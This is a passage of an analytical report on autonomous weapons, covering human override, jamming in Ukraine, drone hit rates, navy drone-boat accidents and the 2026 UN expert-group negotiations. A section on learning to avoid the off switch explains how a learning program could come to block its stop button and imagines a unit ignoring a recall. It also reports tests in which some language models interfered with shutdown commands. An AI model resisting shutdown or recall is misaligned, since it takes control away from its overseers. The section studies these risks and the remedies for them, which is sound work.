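Some of the rules are also hard to write as code. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers can disagree about that even when they have all the facts. Musandu himself would have left that broader judgment to the people who deploy the weapon.

### Weapons that learn

The recognisers in newer weapons are learned models. Programmers show the model a large number of labelled examples, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model labels most of them correctly. Learned models recognise things far better than hand-written rules did, but it is harder to know what they have learned. Haug and colleagues recall one that was trained to detect wolves and labelled a husky as a wolf. All its wolf pictures had snow in them, and so did the picture of the husky. That model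 is about ten years old and today's are much better, but its makers found the fault only because they looked for it after a mistake.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue for separate rules for any weapon or advisory system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force. These rules would not cover Harpy, because it does simple tracking and behaves predictably.

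One of their concerns is performance in unfamiliar places. They describe a model trained on pictures from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time its makers adjust it to do better on the European range, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until it is used there. For the same reason, 300,000 successful trials in a German forest would be weak evidence of its error rate in a desert.

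Errors in learned models are harder to correct than mechanical faults because the models are opaque. An engineer can find the broken spring in a failed mine, but when a learned model labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, there may be no single fault to find, and the makers cannot be sure whether it will happen again. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how such a system would behave, so testers had to rely on watching it in as many situations as they could arrange.

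A model can also become less accurate without changing. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a long war, so that its soldiers no longer look like those in the training pictures. The remedy is to retrain the model, but the retrained version may make new mistakes. It is in effect a new weapon, and strictly speaking the trials have to start again. A manufacturer that sends out an update every week will have released more than 40 newer versions by the time it finishes 300 days of trials on the first.

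Testers can shorten the work by rerunning old trials in simulation and concentrating on whatever has changed. This helps with known situations, but the army still has to choose between a thoroughly tested model and one that recognises the enemy's new uniforms.

The arguments in both of these 2025 papers rest on general knowledge of machine learning and on illustrative scenarios, and neither paper includes trials of an actual weapon. Armies and manufacturers rarely publish their trial results, so outsiders cannot say how often such weapons fail in practice.

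### Learning to avoid the off switch

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives points for good results, and gradually learns to repeat whatever has earned the most. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) explains how such a program could come to interfere with its own off switch. Suppose an operator sometimes presses a stop button while a robot is learning. If the robot happens to block the way to the button on one attempt, nobody can stop it, so that attempt lasts longer and earns more points. The program then becomes more likely to block the button again, without having to fear being switched off or know what the button is for.

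Riedl and Harrison illustrated this in a toy world of squares on a screen. Over 1,000 steps, the program earned 10 points for each step on a blue square and lost one point for each step anywhere else. Without interruptions it could earn 9,967 points. When a simulated person kept pressing a stop button and moving the program off the blue square, it earned 5,655 points, 4,312 fewer. A 20-step detour to disable the button would lower its score by only about 220 points, so a program that was still learning could gain a great deal by taking the detour.

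In the run that scored 5,655, however, the interruptions began only after training had finished, and the program never disabled the button. It had stopped learning, so it kept acting as before and scored lower. An army can get much of the same protection by not letting a weapon learn in the field. That restriction would not protect against a system that can plan ahead and work out, without having experienced a shutdown, that one would prevent it from finishing its task. In computer tests reported since 2025, some large language models have interfered with shutdown commands to complete a task.

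A system is safely interruptible if it does not learn from interruptions either to avoid the off switch or to seek it. Riedl and Harrison describe a method, published by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong in 2016, that changes the learning rule so that events after an interruption do not affect the value the program gives to its earlier actions. The program then has no record of having lost points. The drawback is that one setting in the rule has to change slowly enough during training, and engineers can find the right pace only by experiment.

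More obvious remedies tend to fail. If the designers hide the button from the robot's sensors, it can still learn that locking a certain door leads to longer runs. If they award extra points for each interruption, too few will not change its behaviour, and too many will teach it to get itself stopped. Riedl and Harrison propose switching the program to a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it keeps earning points there while the real robot stands still. A weapon would need a simulated battlefield that the program could not tell from the real one, which would make its off switch much more complex.

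Colijn and Podar imagine an autonomous unit that is ordered to defend a position at all costs and ignores a recall because it conflicts with that order. They give no example of a real weapon doing this. A weapon that only recognises targets has little opportunity to ignore a recall in this way, but the danger grows as designers give weapons more freedom to choose their own routes and methods.

A separate relay in the firing circuit, like the one that would protect a robot from a frozen computer, also helps here, because software cannot learn to bypass a switch it cannot operate. But a drone that chooses its own route could still avoid the stop command by flying where the radio signal is poor. If training runs tended to last longer in valleys with poor reception, the drone might learn to prefer valleys. A heartbeat signal would remove that advantage, because the drone would shut down when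 it lost contact, and training would teach it to stay within range.

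## Jamming in Ukraine and the price of stopping when the link fails, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, designers in Ukraine have had to choose what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, because both armies depend on drones and jam heavily. An enemy can defeat a drone that shuts down by jamming alone, while one that carries on can get through the jamming but its operator can no longer call it back.

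### How many drones the jammers stop

Most strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones (FPVs), small quadcopters that a pilot flies by radio while watching video through goggles. When jamming succeeds, the drone crashes, or returns to base if it has that function, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). Pilots then switch to other frequencies, and the jammers follow them.

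CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large stations disrupt wide areas, while portable sets protect a valuable vehicle or bunker within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses that distance in 7 to 11 seconds, so the portable sets cut the link in the final seconds of the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

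The best count of losses comes from Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, he reports that the team lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming, about 3 per cent more to Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning, and at least another 3 per cent to interference from other drones. His count covers one team in one hard-fought sector, but he had no commercial interest in the results.

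The 31 per cent understates the effect of jamming on Jajcay's team, because it covers only drones that took off. The team hit its target in 43 per cent of sorties. That rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had turned down because of interference, weather or technical faults. While the Russian jammers were running, Russian drones in the area could not fly either.

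Figures for Russian losses come from less impartial sources. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays an estimate for the larger Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claims to suppress "up to 95%" of enemy drones. The corps published the claim on a day honouring its jamming specialists, and the figure may be a peak rather than an average.

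### What a drone can do when the signal goes

The drone can fly home and be used again, but only if it knows where it is, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link. The FPVs Jajcay flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so they could not have found their way back. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a more capable drone that recognises landmarks such as crossroads and can either go home or fly on until it picks up satellite signals again. A drone that returns by itself also brings a live warhead back to the people who launched it, and an enemy may be able to follow it to them.

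Landing avoids this, but leaves up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive in a field, much like a mine. The enemy may also collect the drone. Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee, the semi-autonomous drone described earlier, and wrote an admiring report on its electronics, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). CSIS notes that an adversary can copy captured hardware within weeks, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt their software.

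A drone that loiters until the link returns lets its operator decide then what to do with it, but its battery may last only minutes and the jamming can outlast it. FPVs don't have this option because they were built for racing and cannot really hover or linger. A drone that self-destructs leaves nothing to capture and no live charge on the ground, but the operator loses the drone and anyone underneath is put in some danger.

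Ukrainian pilots also use a method that falls between stopping and attacking. When interference begins, the pilot of a drone with the widely used VGI-9 guidance system can switch on a "cruise control" that holds its height, speed and direction. The drone flies straight through the jammed area, and the pilot looks for a target on the far side. CSIS calls this a "fail-safe" because the drone does not crash. In weapons engineering, the term usually means the opposite of what happens here, where the warhead keeps flying while nobody can stop it. The drone does not pick a target while the link is down, but if the link never comes back, it will eventually come down at a random place.

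The fifth option is to finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. The New York Times describes a Bumblebee strike on warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot and his navigator checked the building against a map and locked on. The drone lost its signal on the way down and hit the building anyway. Nobody knows whether it harmed any Russian soldiers.

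When a drone steers itself after lock-on, a human still chooses the target but cannot reverse that choice if the link fails. The drone can also now lock on from further away. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that could steer a drone for the last 400 metres in its early versions and 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 100 km/h, that increases the time between lock-on and impact from about 14 seconds to 72. In 72 seconds a crew can climb out of a vehicle and surrender, or an ambulance can pull up beside it. The pilot can still break off the attack while the link works. In a NORDA test that The New York Times watched, the pilot twice let a drone dive at a company car and took back control just before it would have hit, which he could not have done under jamming.

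Finally, a drone can search for a new target by itself. It then needs no link after launch and is a fully autonomous weapon.

### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone avoids the choice as long as its cable is intact. It unspools a glass fibre as thin as fishing line, which carries commands to the drone and high-quality video back to the operator. Forces News reports that this makes the drone immune to jamming and harder to detect, and that one Ukrainian manufacturer has shown what it says is a 50-kilometre spool.

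Of all the answers to jamming, this one weakens human override least, because the pilot can see the target clearly and call off the attack until the last moment. It also allows ambushes in which the drone lands beside a road and waits for hours until a vehicle passes. The waiting drone resembles a mine, except that a person looks at each vehicle before attacking, as with the command-fired devices that the Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit.

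The drawbacks of fibre are mostly practical. Jajcay, who had not flown these drones himself, reports that the fibre can snag on obstacles and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model, and cable was in short supply. Several pilots he spoke to were resisting the switch to fibre. If the fibre snaps, the drone loses its link, so its designers still have to decide what it does next.

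### Hit rates, and who reported them

Automatic guidance in the last stretch works by comparing successive video frames. The pilot places a box around the target, and software on the drone tracks the pattern inside the box and steers towards it. One company that CSIS visited makes a computer module for this that costs $50 to $100.

The published hit rates come from people with different interests. CSIS's figures rest on interviews with Ukrainian officers, who want more of these drones, and with manufacturers, who sell them. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Bumblebee figure is from a sales pamphlet that a journalist obtained. The HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, has the most contested record. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays figures that the newspaper Die Welt found in a Ukrainian document submitted to the German defence ministry. RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17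 targets in Lithuania* covers a later exercise, and Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* gives the company's account.

| Drone | Automatic guidance | Hit rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team's radio FPVs | No | 43% | Jajcay, from his own count |
| Radio FPVs generally | No | 10–20% | Officers and manufacturers, to CSIS |
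| The same with guidance | Yes | 70–80% | Officers and manufacturers, to CSIS |
| Bumblebee | Yes | Over 70% | Its seller |
| HX-2 in Ukraine | In part | 5 of 14 (36%) | A Ukrainian document, via Militarnyi |
| HX-2 in Lithuania | Yes | 15 of 17 (88%) | RazomUA |
| HX-2 in other military tests | Yes | Close to 100% | Helsing |

CSIS says guidance raises the hit rate to three or four times its unguided level, although its own figures imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The gain depends heavily on the starting rate, and 75 per cent is less than double Jajcay's 43 per cent. CSIS also heard that skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so much of the benefit probably goes to beginners. In July 2024, before such drones were common, a Ukrainian official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Interviewees who repeated a similar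 number months later may have been reporting an expectation as well as a measurement.

CSIS's interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. Such a strike will reach a tank but may miss the thin armour that a skilled pilot would aim for. Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons were brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Their account fits the CSIS figures if skilled pilots are scarce and radio interference is heavy.

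The HX-2 hit its target much less often at the front in Ukraine (five hits in 14 attacks) than on the test range (15 in 17). With so few attacks, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent at the front and from 64 to 99 per cent on the test range, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the Ukrainian trial was a poor test of automatic guidance, because some of the promised AI components were missing and jamming repeatedly cut the link to the operators, according to Bloomberg's reporting in RBC-Ukraine. Helsing (2026) replied that the unit which tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 of them.

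Automatic guidance has spread quickly. Only about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules, though drones under full human control still caused most of the wounds. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes larger fixed-wing drones with AI guidance hitting Russian supply convoys from the spring of 2026, and considers the jamming problem largely solved.

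### Who chooses the target

A person chooses the targets for the drones behind these numbers. CSIS found in 2025 that a pilot confirmed the target before the software took over. Russian practice looked similar. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that the makers of Tyuvik, a Russian homing drone, said it struck autonomously only after an operator had chosen the target. In June 2026, DroneXL (2026) still found that the most effective AI-guided drones in Ukraine did not choose their own targets and flew only the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously.

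Other reports, however, suggest that some drones can attack autonomously. The Ukrainian company Saker announced in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out fully autonomous attacks on a small scale, but nobody had independently verified this when CNAS published *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024). According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Scout seeks out 47 preset categories of equipment, as well as infantry. The newspaper adds that Russia's Lancet may also strike autonomously, though the degree of human involvement is unclear. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cuts off their pilots.

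The sources disagree partly because they address different questions. The New York Times found no publicly known drone that automated every step of a mission, but a drone doesn't have to do that to be autonomous under the US definition. If a pilot flies a drone to a road and releases it, and it then picks out a truck by itself, it has selected its own target. The same article reports that some drones can already identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight, and that the company X-Drone has trained software to find a stationary object such as an oil tank and hit it with no pilot at the controls.

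At least a few systems in Ukraine can choose a target within a preset category and area. Public evidence does not show how often anyone uses them that way. Attacks on targets chosen by humans are much better documented, and nearly all the performance figures come from them.

### A hundred drones

A hypothetical example shows what an army gives up by making its drones stop when they lose contact. Suppose it launches 100 drones, and 60 lose contact after their pilots have locked on to a target. If those 60 go inert, they hit nothing. If they continue over open ground, suppose 80 per cent hit the target and 2 per cent hit something the pilot did not mean to attack. The army then gets 48 more hits and 1.2 mistaken strikes, or 40 hits for each mistake.

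The software's task is harder near a village. The NORDA test used a single car on an open road, with no traffic, parked vehicles or power lines to interfere. Suppose that near a village only 60 per cent of the drones hit their target, 20 per cent hit something else, and the commander regards one wrongful strike as cancelling out ten hits.

| If the 60 drones carry on | Open ground | Near a village |
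|---|---|---|
| Extra hits | 48 | 36 |
| Wrongful strikes | 1.2 | 12 |
| Hits minus ten times the wrongful strikes | +36 | −84 |

When the link fails, the commander should let the drones carry on over open ground and make them stop near the village. Someone who thought a wrongful strike only twice as bad as a lost hit would let them carry on in both places, while someone who thought it fifty times as bad would make them stop in both.

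A commander whose drones stop when the link fails can also launch more of them. Of every 100 launched, 40 keep their link and 32 hit, so 48 extra hits would take another 150 drones. These would cost $75,000 at Jajcay's figure of $500 per sortie. Sixty of the 150 would keep their link and attack. If their pilots also make mistakes 2 per cent of the time, they will hit the wrong thing 1.2 times, as often as the drones that carried on would have. Over open ground, then, stopping protects nobody unless pilots use the link to call off bad attacks.

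The village case is different if a pilot with a working link can keep the hit rate at 80 per cent and the error rate at 2 per cent. The army could then replace the 36 lost hits by launching about 113 more drones, for about $56,000, and would make 0.9 wrongful strikes instead of 12. That looks worthwhile, provided the army has the drones and the target, unlike a convoy, stays in place until the second wave arrives.

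The number of drones that lose contact also depends on how much the enemy gains by jamming. An enemy who learns that jamming makes every drone harmless will buy more jammers, which may raise the number from 60 to 90. If jamming achieves little, the enemy has less reason to do it, especially since it grounds the enemy's own drones too.

One compromise is to load a map into the drone and let it finish an attack after losing contact only where no civilians are nearby. But the drone must know where it is, and the jamming that cuts its link may also disrupt its navigation, so jamming can defeat both the operator's control and the map restriction.

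On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones on their way to a Russian oil facility struck an oil facility in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was also discussing a theory that the drones, possibly confused by jamming, had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has confirmed this theory. A time limit is less precise than a geographic limit but harder to disrupt, because a drone can carry its own clock.

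### When someone else uses the switch

An override needs a communication link to the weapon, which an enemy may also be able to use. The FPVs in Jajcay's unit used unencrypted analogue signals, and two drones on the same channel, even by accident, usually caused a crash. Coded messages make commands much harder to imitate, as with the heartbeat signal, but they do nothing against plain noise.

The harm from a forged command depends on what the command can do. If a drone already stops whenever it loses contact, forging a stop order achieves no more than jamming. If the drone carries on through jamming, a stop order gives the enemy a new way to stop it, so designers may be tempted to leave that command out. A forged order to change target is far worse in either case, since it could send the drone back at its own side. Designers can limit that risk by having the drone accept a stop order, but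 not a new target, after the final lock-on.

The control channel may also belong to someone else. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation into the US Navy's use of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, to control uncrewed boats. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of them adrift off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, the network had struggled to carry enough data to control many vehicles at once. Reuters had also reported that Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops during an attempt to retake territory. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought the risk of an outage was worth accepting because the service was so cheap and widely available. That may be true for communications in general, but if a supervised weapon uses one company's network, that company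 can cut off the operator's ability to stop it.

### Boats that stopped in the wrong place

The Navy's tests in 2025 also showed that stopping can be dangerous. In May, as sailors were launching about 30 drone boats off California, boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their commands and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of the follow-up report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarises Anduril's reply that such problems are typical of weapons development.

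In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. The first boat stopped when it failed, as a cautious designer would want. The collision happened because the second boat did not stop or steer around it.

An idle boat is therefore safe only if everything around it can detect that it has stopped and steer clear. Lights and an automatic radio warning would help, but in war they would also help the enemy find it. A boat carrying explosives would be more dangerous, because once adrift it would threaten passing ships much as the loose mines that governments tried to control in 1907 did. A quadcopter that stops its motors falls on whatever is below.

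The accident that came closest to killing someone involved a drone boat starting rather than stopping. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing the drone out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". A spokesperson did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

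A link that can stop a machine can often start it too. A switch that physically disconnects the engine whenever the boat is under tow would have blocked the command, wherever it came from. A person told Reuters that both this accident and the July collision involved human error as well as software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

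### Whether an enemy will wait for a human

Officials who want fewer restrictions on autonomous weapons usually cite military competition. Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human when required "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that his country had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Ukraine was under invasion, and when jamming brings down a drone there, an infantryman may have to do its job.

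Other officers and analysts reply that commanders need to keep control of the weapon for military reasons too. A senior US special operations officer quoted by Semafor urged caution, so that AI uses force "only where we intend it". Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that the reasons for keeping a human on the loop are not only moral. Analysts at the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies want human commanders to remain able to intervene, redirect or terminate at every level, because current systems cannot accurately interpret intent.

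David Petraeus, a retired US general, and his co-author accept parts of both positions. They argue in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that jamming is already cutting the links between operators and machines, and that autonomous systems will soon work together in large units. If so, commanders will have to exercise most of their control in advance. According to Hvylya, the two want commanders to set geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and abort conditions before launch, and to plan for communications failures. They also warn that opposing autonomous systems could escalate a fight within minutes.

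Unlike a stop button, limits set before launch still work under jamming, but they cover only what the commander thought of beforehand. If a ceasefire is signed an hour after launch, a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to stop. Its time limit therefore has to be short enough for the commander to accept the risk that it will attack after a ceasefire.

The evidence from Ukraine partly supports the argument from competition. Jamming brings down a large share of ordinary radio drones, and an army that refused to let any drone finish an attack without a link would be at a serious disadvantage. But the reported gains come from drones that attack targets people have chosen, so they do not show that an army needs to give up that choice to keep pace. At least one Russian drone, Tyuvik, also leaves the choice to people, according to its makers. Ukraine's long-range strikes also begin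 with human choices. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan before each mission.

The case for drones that choose their own targets is stronger when the link fails before a pilot can see the target, as with a moving convoy far behind the front. It is strongest against other drones, which have nobody aboard to kill by mistake. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, plans sentry drones that would take off from a trench by themselves and ram incoming FPVs, with only seconds to react.

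Transformer calls the wider race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side keeps building because it does not trust the other to stop. If both sides field weapons they cannot recall, neither gains much over the other and both have more accidents. A government that fears this can still keep the ability to recall its own weapons wherever doing so would lose it few hits. Fibre-optic drones already make recall possible within the length of their cable, whatever the enemy builds.

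## What governments agreed and refused up to November 2026

By 2023 China, the United States and NATO had said in official texts that people should be able to switch an autonomous weapon off. None of these texts said what the weapon should do if jamming blocks the order to switch off. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE drafted more detailed rules, and the parties to the CCW had to decide how much of that detail to accept.

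### The off switch becomes policy

In April 2018 China gave the GGE a working paper that listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it can kill, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it attacks regardless of conditions or targets, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, a manufacturer can take it out of the category by adding a stop button, even one that fails under jamming.

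In 2022 China used the same five features to describe weapons it called unacceptable. It called weapons acceptable if humans always control them and can suspend them at any time. A drone that keeps flying after losing its link fits neither description, because its operator can stop it while the link works but not after it is lost.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. NATO used almost the same words in its AI strategy of October 2021. In 2023 the United States led a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. The declaration mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only as examples of how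 to respond to unintended behaviour.

These three Western texts support human override only for a machine that misbehaves. An operator may also need to stop a weapon that is working as designed, because a ceasefire has begun or an ambulance has pulled up beside the target. The texts do even less for safe failure, since a drone that loses contact and carries on as programmed is not misbehaving. They address simplicity only by requiring that military AI have well-defined uses, which a very complicated program for recognising tanks can meet.

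### What "and/or" permits

*Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), went further. Under one clause, states should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The "and/or" allows a weapon to have only an override, only a timer, or both. To see how much these options differ, suppose an army launches drones that can search for targets for three hours. Half an hour later the commander wants them all to stop, but jamming keeps the order from reaching 60 per cent of them.

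| Design | Average time a drone stays live after the order, with a 45-minute timer | With a two-hour timer |
|---|---|---|
| Override only (no timer) | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Timer only | 15 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Both | 9 minutes | 54 minutes |

The override makes little difference when the timer is short, and a drone with only a long timer is no better than one with only an override. The clause set no maximum for the timer and did not define "timely", so an army could argue that every design in the table complied. A short timer, however, takes more than two hours of searching away from every flight.

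There is a reasonable case for the "or", since a missile that flies for 40 seconds hardly needs a kill switch and a torpedo may have no link for receiving orders. But the same wording would let an army field a drone that searches for hours and can be stopped only by radio. The 1996 landmine rules are stricter because they require anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance to have both a timer and a back-up.

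The draft also did not cover what a weapon should do if it lost contact with its operator. A weapon that kept attacking after losing contact could still satisfy the clause, provided that its override worked while the operator was in contact. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 comes closer to requiring safe failure, because it sets out when a weapon must break off an attack.

### Simplicity as a set of limits

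The December draft listed ways to limit what a weapon does, but did not tell designers to keep it simple. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use.

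These limits resemble the compromise in which a complicated recogniser operates within simple boundaries, and they too can work under jamming. But the draft, like Directive 3000.09, set no figures, so a perimeter could enclose an area as small as a car park or as large as a sea.

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the final report that omitted one of these limits. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. Under the restriction, the weapon would not have had to determine whether a civilian object was still a lawful target, which is one of the hardest judgements.

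The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The Mine Ban Treaty defines anti-personnel mines in almost the same words. The ban would cover the fence gun, however simple or easy to switch off, but not a weapon that attacks only radars.

The July draft required the ways in which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these four words was in the December text. They come closest to the purpose of simplicity, which is to let people know in advance what a weapon will do. But they do not limit the number of parts or lines of code, so a complicated weapon could pass if its makers had tested it well enough.

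### Control or care

Governments had to agree that people should control automated weapons before they could agree on an off switch. At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Varella works for a peace organisation that wants a ban, but the disagreement is not in doubt, as the two governments with the most objections repeatedly raised it.

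The choice between "judgement and care" and "control" affects the human override. A commander can exercise judgement and care once, before launch, and then lose all contact with the weapon. "Control" at least suggests that somebody can still intervene. Governments that object to "control" argue that the existing laws of war do not use the term. Pakistan replied that what mattered was whether the safeguards suited this century's problems.

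By early September, a draft paragraph on "control and human judgement" contained the phrase "as feasible". Sri Lanka warned that this could make a duty optional, because an army in heavy fighting might call supervision unfeasible. The worry is realistic under jamming, which makes supervision hardest where an army most wants to use these weapons.

At least one American proposal did not weaken the text. In two paragraphs, one of them about automation bias, delegates disagreed over whether states should reduce the problem each described "as feasible" or "as far as possible". The United States suggested dropping both qualifiers, and Britain and the chair agreed.

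### The argument over predictability

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the fourth day, its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, cut a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons from the draft and circulated the revised version. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. His explanation comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that may get individual words wrong.

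The revised draft also omitted "explainable" but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate, the United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph. It had concerns about the terms and wanted a clearer connection between such measures and compliance with the laws of war. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the terms set, especially "traceable".

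Türkiye raised the more technical objection that nobody can guarantee that a learning system, or any complex system including a human operator, will be absolutely predictable. It would have accepted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably" and did not ask for deletion.

Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was impossible and was open to a qualifier. But it argued that commanders cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour is predictable, and that without traceability nobody can be held accountable for an attack. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate the harm to civilians, as the law requires, if it could not predict what its weapon would do.

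The supporters had the better argument. "Adequately predictable" would have met Türkiye's objection, and a delegate from Nottingham University offered definitions that answered much of Israel's. She defined reliability, for example, as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, which engineers can estimate from trials. The definitions didn't set a threshold, and governments could hardly have agreed in a day and a half whether to accept one mistake in 1,000 attacks or one in 100,000.

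### Design and development

The December draft had also said that states must take its prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. Russia wanted to delete this provision because it thought governments would obviously take the GGE's understandings into account at each stage of a weapon's life. It proposed instead to restore a passage from the 2019 report on considering risks, including unintended engagements and loss of control of the system, during design and testing. South Korea thought this passage could be a good replacement.

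Brazil answered that the provision was not redundant, because nothing else in the text applied all the measures to the design phase, which Brazil considered the most critical. Pakistan added that keeping the provision would do little harm even if it were redundant.

Brazil's point is decisive for safe failure. A commander can order a 20-minute limit only if the drone has a clock that can disarm it. In the hour before an attack, soldiers cannot add such a clock, a separate relay in the firing circuit, or a brake that locks when the power fails, so rules about use come too late to require them. The Russian alternative would have kept design in the text, but its wording, "considering" a risk, would not have obliged anyone to build a timer.

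The draft also called for a legal review of modifications to weapons already in service. The United States said it could not accept that subparagraph, although the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially.

### What the final report kept

The GGE adopted the report by consensus early on Saturday 5 September, having stopped the clock on Friday evening to stay within its mandate. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains no references to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also omits ethical considerations and refers only to international humanitarian law (the laws of war) rather than to all international law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States.

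The Washington Post gave more detail, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Post's article, describes a closed meeting on the last day with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. It says the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came too quickly for smaller delegations to follow. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that one deleted safeguard would have had humans review targets selected by AI. Austria supported part of this account, telling a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

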